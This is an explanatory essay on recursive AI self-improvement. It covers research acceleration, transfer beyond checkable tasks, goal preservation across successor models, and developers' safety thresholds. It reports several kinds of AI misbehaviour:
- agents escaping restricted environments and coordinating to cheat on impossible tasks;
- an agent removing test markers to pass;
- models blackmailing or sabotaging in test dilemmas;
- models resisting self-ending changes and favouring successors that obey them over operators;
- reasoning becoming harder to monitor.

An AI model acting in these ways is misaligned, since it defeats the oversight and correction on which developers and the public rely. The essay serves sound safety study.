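Even a speed-up that comes entirely from AI can fade. Suppose that people and chips from outside keep algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, with λ and β both equal to 1. AI then suddenly multiplies research effort by four, but gets no better at research after that. Efficiency rises ninefold in the first year, which is two years' normal progress. It rises 3.7-fold in the second year and 3.2-fold in the third, then settles back to about threefold a year because the researchers have used up the easier ideas. This temporary boost would look like one year at double speed, though the comparison with METR's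 index is only approximate because the index also reflects training compute.

Cotra agrees that ideas get harder to find but draws a more worrying conclusion. If AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the faster pace, and the pace has held for several months, then its help has probably been growing. She estimates that the gain in labour needed today is around tenfold. Another year at double speed would make it much less likely that the boost was a one-off. It still wouldn't prove that the loop sustains itself, because the companies would have kept adding chips and staff.

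The deciding test is to measure how long each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes without outside resources. A large developer could give a research programme a fixed set of chips and a fixed staff, and let it use only AI systems it had trained on those chips. If the first doubling took 7.6 months, as it does when efficiency triples each year, the fourth would take about five months with β at 0.8 and nearly 13 with β at 1.25. If doubling times kept shrinking over four or more rounds, that would be strong evidence that each improvement makes the next one easier. If they lengthened even as the AI became a better researcher, continued acceleration would depend on more chips or people from outside.

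## Whether the gains reach work outside the tests

Training on tasks that a program can check has made AI much better at mathematics, programming and finding security flaws. AI is also improving at work that is hard to check, but it started from a lower level. It is unclear whether both kinds of work will keep improving together, so an AI could get faster and faster at improving its own training while the rest of its work improved slowly.

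### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps an AI find better algorithms, from broad capability, which makes it productive in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds directly back into AI research. The software-repairing agent needs narrow capability to speed up a training program and broad capability to work out what a customer means by "it's slow on Mondays".

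The condition for self-sustaining acceleration involves only narrow capability. For broad capability to accelerate too, better algorithms must keep improving it. The pass-through is the percentage rise in broad capability from a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency. If each doubling of efficiency raises efficiency's growth rate by 15%, as in the earlier example with β at 0.8, broad capability accelerates only if the pass-through falls by less than about 13% per doubling. The table shows each quantity's growth rate relative to its starting rate.

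| Doublings of efficiency so far | Growth of efficiency | Growth of broad capability, if pass-through falls 10% per doubling | The same, if it falls 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.18 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.43 |

In the last column, algorithms eventually improve four times as fast as at the start, while broad capability improves less than half as fast. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, whereas other practical skills may depend on data that AI lacks. They acknowledge that separating the two so cleanly is a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably extend to much of mathematics and programming, so it would affect the economy, though very unevenly, and it might eventually reach other work.

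An AI that improved at research but lagged at other work would also earn less money to buy more chips. Erdil and Barnett argue that ordinary jobs are worth far more than research, so such an AI would miss most of the potential revenue.

The narrow acceleration could also be brief. Suppose a training run takes 100 chip-days, 50 for a part that AI can make more efficient and 50 for a part that it can't. Doubling the efficiency of the first part saves 25 chip-days. The next three doublings save 12.5, then 6.3, then 3.1, and the total always stays above 50. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts like this one, which ends unless AI starts improving the other part. They expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new network designs, which take many resources to test.

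### Discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms

If AI's gains were reaching work outside the tests, the rate of discovery should have risen. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) searches public records for changes around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warned that mistakes probably remained.

The clearest change was in security. People and AI systems reported 39 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, between January and early August 2026, compared with 6 in all of 2025. METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39. But in one database, the number of flaws that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while all reported flaws rose by 45%. The smaller increase may be a delay, because attackers often take months to exploit a flaw, or many of the new discoveries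 may matter less.

In mathematics, METR found some acceleration but had trouble measuring it. By August, AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, which is false in three or more dimensions. The evidence has since become much stronger. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in October, and that a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean was ready the next day. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

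These proofs show that training can produce results far beyond any test in the training data. They also come from a field where results can be checked exactly, so an AI can try many approaches and needs only one to work. Ordinary research papers have changed less. Brand's *Where is the acceleration of science?* (June 2026) found that researchers were posting more papers to a large public archive, but that each paper didn't seem to contain more results.

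METR followed seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms toward a measurable goal, such as training a small language model faster or making a chess engine stronger. None showed a clear acceleration. The chess engine Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and its developers have credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. This is puzzling because progress on these problems is easy to check, and it suggests that easy checking can't be enough by itself to make discovery accelerate.

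METR suggests several explanations. People may have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws than on these optimisation problems, or the problems may suit language models less well. AI companies may also be keeping their best algorithms secret, and Anthropic has limited how much one of its public models will help with building leading language models. The public record therefore doesn't contradict the speed-up METR found inside Anthropic, but it suggests that access to a public model is not yet enough for rapid progress in algorithms, which matters for an agent working outside a laboratory.

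Where AI helps people come up with ideas faster, they still need to test those ideas, so testing may become the bottleneck. A self-improving AI could face the same problem in any field where experiments are slow.

### Tests compared with daily work

A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which an AI's chance of success falls to 50%. The people know little about each project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours.

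METR says that its tasks are "much cleaner" than real work. They have clear instructions and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to define. AI agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and worse again when people judged the whole result instead of a program scoring it. In March 2026, METR estimated in its *Notes* that project maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults.

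When OpenAI's researchers give its agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finish 46% of them, according to OpenAI measurements reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both statements can be true, but the agents still fail to finish more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

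*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses a stricter standard, the length of task at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. Extrapolating from general test scores gives 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September, but Naam's comparison implies only about 12 minutes for tasks inside OpenAI and 9 minutes for tasks inside Google. Part of that difference comes from comparing different models, but when Naam matches the models, the extrapolated figure is still 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

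The gap is probably real but smaller than it looks. The larger figures are extrapolations, and METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Employees may also assign tasks that nobody could complete. If one task in five were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. Length doesn't seem to be the main reason for failure. Tasks of two to four hours are at least ten times as long as a 12-minute task, but success falls only from 80% to 46%. Missing background knowledge and unclear requests could explain why so many short tasks fail.

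If the time horizon on employees' tasks doubled every four months, as METR's has, it would make up a 33-fold gap in about 20 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than in the forecasts. Four months is a short time to judge a trend by, but this growth rate matters more than the size of today's gap.

### Judgement and the difficulty of measuring it

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models are weaker when a task needs judgement. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked the models to design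 new tests of AI, a normal part of its staff's work, and the staff considered none of the designs useful.

Models have still improved at designing tests. METR rates the newest ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". METR's staff would presumably need work of a higher standard than this before they actually used it. The improvement is some of the better evidence that progress isn't limited to checkable tasks, though Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends in work like test design to remain hard to establish.

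Measuring long tasks is expensive as well. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each one would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million.

The results also depend on how well METR has estimated the time people take to do the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore a better guide to how fast AI is improving on these tasks than to how long a task it can do.

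### Consistency and the case for transfer

An agent working alone also has to be consistent, because even a small error rate matters in a long job. Suppose an agent gets each step right 97% of the time, and any mistake it doesn't fix ruins the job. The table shows how much it helps to notice and correct mistakes, assuming the steps are independent.

| Share of mistakes it corrects | Chance of completing 50 steps | Chance of completing 500 steps |
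|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | Almost zero |
| Half | 47% | 0.05% |
| 90% | 86% | 22% |
| 99% | 99% | 86% |

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports the optimistic view, held by many people, that once AI has learned the planning and error correction needed for tasks lasting weeks, it will also be able to do tasks lasting months. The argument is based on arithmetic, since each tenfold cut in uncorrected mistakes lets an agent do jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success. Planning and error correction should also be useful in almost any job.

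The argument is stronger for longer tasks than for tasks that are hard to check. An agent has to notice a mistake before it can correct it. A failed test reveals a programming error, but an agent gets no such clear sign that a research question is dull or that a customer wanted something else. An agent that corrects 99% of its mistakes in code might correct only half of its mistakes in other work.

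Some skills do transfer. The self-taught model in *Absolute Zero* practised only on programming puzzles but also improved at mathematics, though answers in mathematics can be checked too. METR has found similar exponential growth in AI's time horizon outside software, although the horizon varies greatly between fields.

Other evidence suggests that the largest gains are in the skills that developers train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted. It finds no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems in which models can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on working without tools, but adds that it has too little earlier data to be sure. Leading models also score near chance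 in *TASTE*, the test of judging research proposals, which suggests that judgement doesn't improve automatically with other skills.

To measure directly how much training on automatically checked tasks improves other work, a developer could take two copies of one model and give only one of them extra training on such tasks. Experts who didn't know which copy they were judging would then assess both on work such as choosing a research question or handling a vague customer complaint. Comparing old models with new ones can't isolate the effect of this training, because new models also differ in size, data and training on human preferences.

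It would take several generations to tell whether self-improvement stays narrow. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that benchmarks may not reflect how much real work AI has automated, so the developer would also have to track results in actual use, such as how many customers returned with the same fault within three months. Suppose the first successor gained 10 points on checked tasks and 4 on the experts' assessment. If the third successor gained another 10 on checked tasks but only 1 on the experts' assessment, and its repairs lasted no longer than before, the AI would be getting better mainly at the kind of work it trains on. If the gain on the experts' assessment stayed near 4 while new generations arrived faster, the acceleration would be reaching work outside the tests.

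## Whether successors keep the goals they were meant to have

A successor can be better than its predecessor at every kind of work and still pursue goals that nobody intended. Alignment is the task of giving an AI the goals its makers intended, and in a closed loop AI would do that task. Developers have found training methods that make a model behave well in situations its training didn't cover. They don't yet know whether the good behaviour would last through many generations without human correction.

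Safety researchers think the closed loop could lead to catastrophe because a mistake in one version's goals could pass to more capable versions without a person approving the next step. By the time people noticed, the AI might have enough money, chips and skill to stop them from correcting it.

### Why agents with different goals might behave alike

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AIs with very different goals would tend to improve themselves, gather resources, protect themselves from being switched off and keep their goals unchanged. Bostrom later made a similar argument. The LessWrong wiki applies it to recursive self-improvement, arguing that an AI, whatever it valued, would probably adopt more of these behaviours as it became more intelligent, because they help with nearly any goal.

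Suppose the software-repairing agent's goal is to complete as many repairs as possible in a year, and it can do 100 a month. If it starts immediately, it completes 1,200. If it first spends two months improving itself and then works 50% faster, it completes 1,500. The calculation would be the same for a different goal, such as translating as many poems as possible.

Similar reasoning applies to the agent's goal. If someone retrains it to want translations instead of repairs, it will complete fewer repairs, so the change is bad by its current goal, even though the retrained agent would be satisfied with it. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is designed to work this way. It can rewrite its utility function only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to the current one.

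The argument assumes that the agent plans ahead, that its goal is fairly open-ended, and that nothing else it values rules these actions out. With a four-month contract, the same agent would complete 400 repairs by starting at once and only 300 by improving itself first. Omohundro described the drives as tendencies that appear unless something counteracts them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed counteracting them by making the AI uncertain about what people want. The AI then has a reason to let people switch it off, because it can learn something about its goal from their decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also treats the argument as conditional and says it doesn't show that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

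The main objection is that nobody writes a goal into a neural network. Training may produce only a collection of habits that vary with the situation. Omohundro explains what would be useful to an agent with a stable goal, but he doesn't show that training produces one. A model could be excellent at repairing software and have no preference about its successor's goals.

This objection is now weaker when applied to gathering resources. In August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI had accidentally given agents impossible tasks. More than 1,200 agents set up a shared message board to coordinate cheating, and hundreds broke out of their restricted environments. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in an interview that the agents worked hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful to the group, though they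 had no specific plan to cheat with it. But some agents sacrificed their own working environments to pass information to others, so they weren't simply trying to preserve themselves.

The incident is weaker evidence that trained models would protect their goals. A model can learn from long, difficult tasks that extra resources usually help. It's less clear how it would learn to care about a later model's goals, unless it had a goal that extended beyond the task.

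### The successor's alignment problem

An agent that wants to preserve its goals also has to be able to. As Lermen points out, preserving them might be easier for an AI that understood how it encodes its preferences.

The software-repairing agent can't tell which parameters encode a preference for honest repairs, so it has to infer the successor's goals from its behaviour, as human developers do. If the agent rewards the successor for every repair that passes a test, the successor might learn to fix faults or to hide them from the test, since both would earn the reward.

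The problem could get worse as successors become more capable. Lermen suggests that a new generation might start exploiting flaws in the training tasks that a less capable generation designed. The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score by removing the markers had similarly exploited a flaw in a test that people designed.

Self-understanding would help an AI pass on its goals, but it wouldn't make those goals the right ones. If people made a mistake in training the first version, an AI that understood itself could preserve that mistake accurately. Lermen expects both kinds of AI to lead by default to loss of human control and the end of the world. He doesn't argue for that prediction in his essay, and his point about successors doesn't depend on it.

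The successor problem also gives an AI a reason not to improve itself. If it cares about its goals and knows it can't check what its successor will want, building the successor puts those goals at risk. It might wait for better methods or ask people for help. An AI with no lasting goals wouldn't have this reason for caution, and neither would one that overestimated its ability to align a successor. Lermen thinks automated researchers could eventually find network designs that are easier to understand, which would reduce the risk.

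### How losses could add up

Suppose each generation keeps 99% of what mattered in the one before, and nobody corrects the losses. After *n* generations, the share that remains is

0.99ⁿ

After 50 generations, this is about 61%. The table shows how much difference it makes if a check in each generation restores a fixed fraction of everything lost so far.

| Correction in each generation | Left after 10 generations | After 50 | After 200 |
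|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| Restores a tenth of what is missing | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| Restores half of what is missing | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Restores half, but can't detect losses in a fifth of what matters | 97% | 91% | 82% |

Even weak correction stops the decline, as long as it covers everything that matters. In the last row, the part the check can't detect keeps shrinking while the rest stays nearly intact.

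The 1% loss is only an illustration, because nobody knows how to measure the share of an AI's goals that a successor has kept. The losses may not be independent. If every generation uses the same training method, the same flaw may push each successor in the same direction. But a more capable successor may understand what people meant better than its predecessor did, and so recover something that was lost.

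The loss might also come all at once. If each generation has a 1% chance of losing everything and a 99% chance of losing nothing, the average after 50 generations is still 61%, but there is now a 61% chance that the successor is as good as the original and a 39% chance that it has none of the intended goals. A successor with none of them might also resist correction, and there would be less time to correct it than in a gradual decline.

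AI can do some of the correcting. Chen and colleagues set AI agents to work on ten behavioural faults, and the agents found fixes that also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents had benchmarks for those faults, and a self-training agent would sometimes have to notice a fault that nobody had measured before. The standard also has to stay the same from one generation to the next. If each version rewrites the tests to suit its own idea of good behaviour, its successor can pass every test while moving further from what people wanted.

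### How a model's idea of itself affects its successor

The arguments about goal preservation assume that a model would treat its successor as a means to an end. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested whether a simpler factor, a model's description of what it is, can also affect how it would build a successor.

Researchers trained copies of five downloadable models to accept different meanings of "I". One copy learned that "I" meant its parameters. Others learned that it meant the process currently running, a family of related models, a goal or a set of preferences. They trained each copy on 1,200 short questions and answers about what the model was and when it would end. Nothing in this material indicated that ending was bad or that the model should prevent it.

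The training still made the models more likely to reject a change that would end whatever they had learned to call "I", by 8 to 52 percentage points depending on the description. They mostly didn't become more protective of other things. For example, a model that identified with its parameters objected to losing the only copy of them but was usually willing to be shut down if an identical copy would take over.

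Hao and Ho then asked each model to imagine that it had developed a much more capable successor, which would replace it. The model could have the successor follow the operator, train the successor as a continuation of itself, or have it put the old model's instructions ahead of the operator's. In a separate question, the model could change the successor's training data, which contained equal shares of six descriptions of the self. The table gives averages across the five models.

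| What the model had learned to call "I" | Successor follows the operator | Successor continues the model | Successor obeys the old model first | Model favours its own description in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added description | 96% | 4% | 0% | Not applicable |
| Its parameters | 85% | 11% | 4% | 77% |
| The running process | 86% | 10% | 4% | 69% |
| Its family of models | 43% | 48% | 8% | 88% |
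| Its goal | 46% | 44% | 10% | 77% |
| Its preferences | 41% | 43% | 17% | 67% |

A successor can share a family, a goal or preferences with the old model, but it can't be the same running process or have the same parameters. This probably explains why the models in the last three rows were much less willing to hand the successor to the operator.

Models with no added description also favoured one of the six descriptions 67% of the time instead of leaving the shares equal, so the figures in the last column are less striking than they look. But when the specially trained models favoured one, it was usually their own.

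In a third test, the old model had no backup, so whatever it identified with could continue only through its successor. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences preserved what they identified with at least 94% of the time. Models without an added description kept their existing preferences 98% of the time, so this tendency didn't come from the new training. A developer who was happy with a model's preferences would want the successor to have them too, but the tendency becomes dangerous when the preferences are wrong and the model is in charge of the successor's training.

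In all of these cases, the models chose between written options in imaginary situations. No model trained a successor or had access to its own parameters. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once. The study is therefore weak evidence about what an agent would do in a real training run, but better evidence that a model can acquire a preference about its successor by accident, from statements that contain no goals. Developers who check training data only for bad instructions could miss this.

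### Alignment training that carries over

To pass on good behaviour to its successor, an AI needs training methods whose effects extend beyond the training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods at Anthropic, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of cases.

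The team first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well. This lowered the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

Another dataset, made up of conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked just as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. These examples were quite different from the test, because the AI never had to choose an action itself. The resulting model also behaved better in a broader automated assessment. Training on dilemmas close to the test improved this broader behaviour less. Such training can therefore make a model look safer than it is, because the test no longer reveals the problem even though most of it remains.

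Claude wrote most of the advice data. It drafted the dilemmas and answers, then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, a document Anthropic staff wrote to set out how Claude should behave. Without the final rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. A self-training agent would have to do similar work, and the result shows that a model can produce data that trains a model to behave better than itself. But the constitution gave Claude a fixed standard, and people designed the procedure and checked the results.

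Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, reducing the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%. In smaller Claude models, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training used tasks meant to make the models harmless. A closed loop would spend much of its training on tasks that reward success at programming or research, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

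The same alignment examples can also produce different values in different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents describing how an AI should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could adopt different values depending on the documents. A self-training agent therefore couldn't be sure of passing on its values just by reusing the data that had worked for it, especially if it had changed other parts of the training.

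Later work has found faults that the blackmail tests missed. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes agents in simulated workplaces that altered records, hid a change to code or mislabelled a transcript. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

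Lindsey's statement is compatible with the results from Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the most obvious training carried over badly and had to try many datasets before finding one that carried over well. They could tell which datasets worked because they had tests that they didn't use in training. An AI that trained its successor would need such tests for each new set of abilities, including abilities that no earlier model had.

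### What people can still check

Faster progress leaves people less time for this checking. If a thorough examination of a new model takes three weeks, people can finish well before the next version when versions appear every six months, but when they appear every week, the model will be three versions out of date by the time the examination ends.

The models are also becoming harder to examine. Developers often look for signs of deception in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning a less reliable guide than GPT-5.6 Sol's. His team is therefore working on ways to monitor what happens inside the network. If those methods improve quickly enough, people or AI systems might detect a bad goal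 before it affects behaviour, and Lermen's successor problem would be easier to solve.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe misalignment throughout their behaviour that it hadn't noticed. Part of the argument was that earlier models had not turned out to have it. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, but thought this was mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

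Their review was fairly brief and relied on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so it isn't an independent test of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. METR reviewed the report's section on automated research in November and again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low.

If the risk is low mainly because models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each successful round of self-improvement raises it. Experience with earlier models is also a weaker guide when AI has changed how the next model learns. Anthropic's report itself lists the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

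Successors could still lose their intended goals even if today's models behave well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests.

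Researchers could settle the question by recording how behaviour changes along a line of successors that people don't correct. They could begin with small models in an isolated system and let each train a successor, continuing for ten generations. They would give some of the first models known faults, such as a tendency to hide failed repairs, and train the others as well as they could. A separate team that hadn't been told which models had the faults would examine every generation with tests that no model had seen.

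The deliberate faults would show whether the team's methods could detect bad goals. If the team found the faults reliably, and the well-trained models lost less good behaviour per generation as they became more capable, that would be good evidence that AI can solve the successor problem. Researchers would then have to repeat the experiment with stronger models, which might recognize a test and behave well only while it lasted. If the losses stayed the same or grew, or if the team missed the faults, a closed loop would be safe only while its models were too weak to do serious harm.

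## Where developers and governments draw the line

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each defined a level of automated AI research at which they would take extra precautions. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had reached the level it set. The company didn't have to stop, because its policy mostly requires security work, monitoring and published reports at that point. Governments have so far left the decision to the companies.

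### The three companies' thresholds

The companies watch for an AI that could do their researchers' work and for AI progress that is much faster than it used to be. Progress could speed up that much while people still took part in every step.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, uses both. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It also counts a "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

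- Anthropic observes or expects its AI's overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as they ever have without it over at least three model generations.
- Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double that rate of progress, two years of gains would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' output would probably produce a much smaller gain.

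The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when it helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. It reaches "Critical" when it is a superhuman AI research scientist, or when it leads to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has separate levels for speeding up AI research and fully automating it.

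| Company | Faster progress | Automation | What the company says it will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the earlier rate | Replaces all its research staff | Strengthen security and monitoring, publish risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI | Five times the 2024 rate | A superhuman research scientist | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster than in the past | Replaces any of its AI research teams at similar cost | Protect the parameters from theft, and make a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

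OpenAI promises the strongest response but would also wait the longest before acting. If progress were five times as fast as before, a six-month wait would allow two and a half years' worth of progress. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects to this delay, to the vague definition of a "generation", and to OpenAI deciding without outside evaluators whether the line has been crossed. It proposes a halt once an independent body finds that AI succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two months. This threshold is clearer on paper but would be hard to measure, because two months is about 336 working hours and METR already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

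### Why a doubling is hard to recognize

In November, METR reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's August risk report. It judged the risk of catastrophe low but thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold. The two judgments are compatible because a company's research can speed up before its models can cause a catastrophe.

The private version of the report implied a speed-up just under 2. Even so, Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. METR's later estimate was 1.9, with a margin of error that also includes the threshold.

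With an estimate so close to 2, the answer depends on the standard of proof. A company that acts only when it is confident of a doubling would carry on, while one that acts whenever it can't rule out a doubling would already have acted. Anthropic's 2024 policy was closer to the second rule, because it required the company to make a case that each model was well short of the threshold. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding that case increasingly hard to make with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI applied the stricter standard to cybersecurity when it announced that it could not rule out that its AI had reached the Critical level.

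Whether the pace has doubled also depends on the baseline. Anthropic was fairly confident that its speed-up in 2025 came mostly from causes other than AI. If those causes alone had raised the pace from 1 to 1.3, and it had stayed there for three generations, a doubling would mean 2.6 on the old scale. An estimate of 1.9 would be well below that.

The measurements also lag behind the true pace. Suppose the pace rises steadily from 1 to 2 over a year and keeps rising at the same rate, and the company tracks the average pace over the previous 12 months. When the true pace reaches 2, the average is only 1.5. The average reaches 2 six months later, when the true pace is 2.5. Anthropic's policy addresses this by letting the company act on what it expects, but a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement.

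Tests of individual models used to give an earlier warning, but the best models now score too high for the tests to do this. For its February report, Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In August the company again called the risk low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, describes that judgement as noticeably less confident.

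Anthropic has also reworded the threshold twice this year. In April it clarified that the threshold refers to the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it decided that a constant or slowing pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that AI's help might continue to only offset a slowdown from other causes, without causing runaway progress. This distinction is sensible for a threshold meant to catch the start of recursive self-improvement, but it also makes the threshold harder to meet, and Anthropic was changing a threshold that applies to itself.

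### What happened when Anthropic crossed it

Anthropic changed its position over about two weeks, in documents for people buying its shares. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

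Anthropic didn't identify those models or give a date or an expected speed-up. METR had seen some of Anthropic's forecasts, but the company had redacted them. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had already concluded from METR's assessment and the policy's wording that the threshold seemed to have been crossed.

Under the policy, Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It will examine its models for bad goals, and test its own safeguards until it finds more weaknesses than outside bug hunters do. Once a model crosses the threshold, an outside reviewer must also examine any risk report that has important redactions.

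Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry than it promises to meet alone. Under that standard, developers should be able to argue strongly that neither a leading state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could steal a model and cause a catastrophe with it, and that the AI itself is unlikely to cause one. Anthropic commits to delaying development if it clearly leads and no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if every competitor that has or will soon have one has strong protections and Anthropic doesn't.

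The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, was stricter. It committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). The argument has some force, because the least careful developer could set the pace if a more careful one stopped. But every leading developer can make the same argument, and none will stop if they all do.

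Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. The pause in releases does little by itself to slow recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model for its own research.

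### Whether people should let the loop close

In March 2024, scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines. One was that no AI should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", which also covered building new AI systems of similar or greater ability. The scientists feared that people could lose control of such systems, with catastrophic results. Their rule applies however fast progress is, so nobody has to measure whether its pace has doubled. But the rule doesn't specify how much approval is enough. A single signature approving a year of automated research might satisfy the wording but would hardly keep people in control.

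In Associated Press' *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, called full autonomy "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He argues that AI works much faster than people, so the process accelerates as AI takes over more of it. In September, Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, meaning that it could do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, is less alarmed, pointing out that developers have for years used each generation of models to write code for the next.

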